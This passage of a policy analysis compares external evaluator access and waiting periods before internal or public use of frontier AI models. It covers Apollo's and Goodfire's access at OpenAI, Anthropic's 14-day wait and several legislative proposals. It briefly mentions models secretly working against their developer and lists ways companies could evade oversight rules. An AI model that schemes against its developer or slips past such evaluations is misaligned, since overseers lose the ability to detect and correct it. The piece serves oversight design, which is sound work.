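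- OpenAI's training did not reward models for secretly working against the company.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

In the first stage, Apollo will get access to selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, and computing power for its own tests. This is a great improvement on the three days it had with GPT-6 Astra. No test before a release could settle the third claim. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will help monitor and debug training runs, which is close to the white-box access Apollo asked for in May.

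The terms only partly meet the Forum's conditions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

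Zvi welcomes the agreements and considers the four evaluators credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI's own description supports him, since the company offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that companies in general have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

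Anthropic announced its 14-day wait only on 30 November, and the wait's value will depend on details that outsiders cannot yet check. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as safety work and that its own records are the only source for the dates. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which shows that a developer can delay its own use of a model without being legally required to. Wang's rule, the nine-month lag and the statutory period of 60 to 90 days were still proposals in early December.

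### How the options compare

The last column of this table lists plausible ways around each option, not things that developers have done.

| Option | When the clock starts | What is blocked | Who can extend it | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum period before release | When evaluators get a near-final model | Public release | A regulator, if the law allows it | Supply an early checkpoint, cap evaluators' use, or rely on the model internally |
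| Wang's rule | When the developer files the fingerprint | Internal use except safety testing | The legislature, by raising X | Use an unregistered checkpoint, understate its ability, or call ordinary work testing |
| Nine-month lag | When the model is trained | Help with AI research | Not specified | Describe research as product development |
| Anthropic's 14 days | After training a model that advances the frontier | Research to improve future models' capabilities | Anthropic | Call the research safety work, or decide that the model does not advance the frontier |
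| Amodei's proposed law | After training | Research to improve future models | A qualified agency | Use the same labels as under the 14-day wait, with a greater risk of detection |
| Patel's amendment | On public release | Building a successor | Not specified | Release the model at a very high price or with tight limits on use |
| Standing access | No clock | Nothing | The company and evaluator, by renewing the contract | Withhold records, remove evidence from reports, or let the contract end |

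Most of the waits before internal use depend on what staff are doing with a model, which is hard to see from outside, whereas a public release is visible to everyone. An earlier deadline is therefore more useful against dangerous internal models but much harder to enforce without someone inside the company.

### Whether standing access replaces a minimum period

Standing access mainly changes when a minimum testing period should run, and could shorten it. An embedded evaluator can build its software and scenarios before a new model is ready, learn how the developer trained the model, and test checkpoints as they appear. It would then need fewer days with the final version than an outsider who hears about a launch ten days in advance.

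Standing access would still need to come with some waiting time, because the right to examine a model does not require the company to wait for the results. If staff start using a checkpoint for research on the day an evaluator first sees it, the model may write code for its successor before the evaluator can warn anyone. A short wait before broad internal use would prevent this. An embedded evaluator could also check the dates, the fingerprints and how the company separates safety work from other research, which are the weak points of a wait that the company supervises alone.

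Even with earlier deadlines or standing access, a brief check before public release would still be useful. Production filters may not be ready until the end of development, and a new model can lack a safeguard its predecessor had, as GPT-6.2 Astra did at first. An evaluator that already knew the model might finish this check in a week.

These alternatives don't help when a developer refuses to admit evaluators. Contracts like Apollo's are voluntary and last only a few months. If a company has no such contract, its public release is often the first thing outsiders can observe, so a legal minimum for that company would still have to include a period before release.
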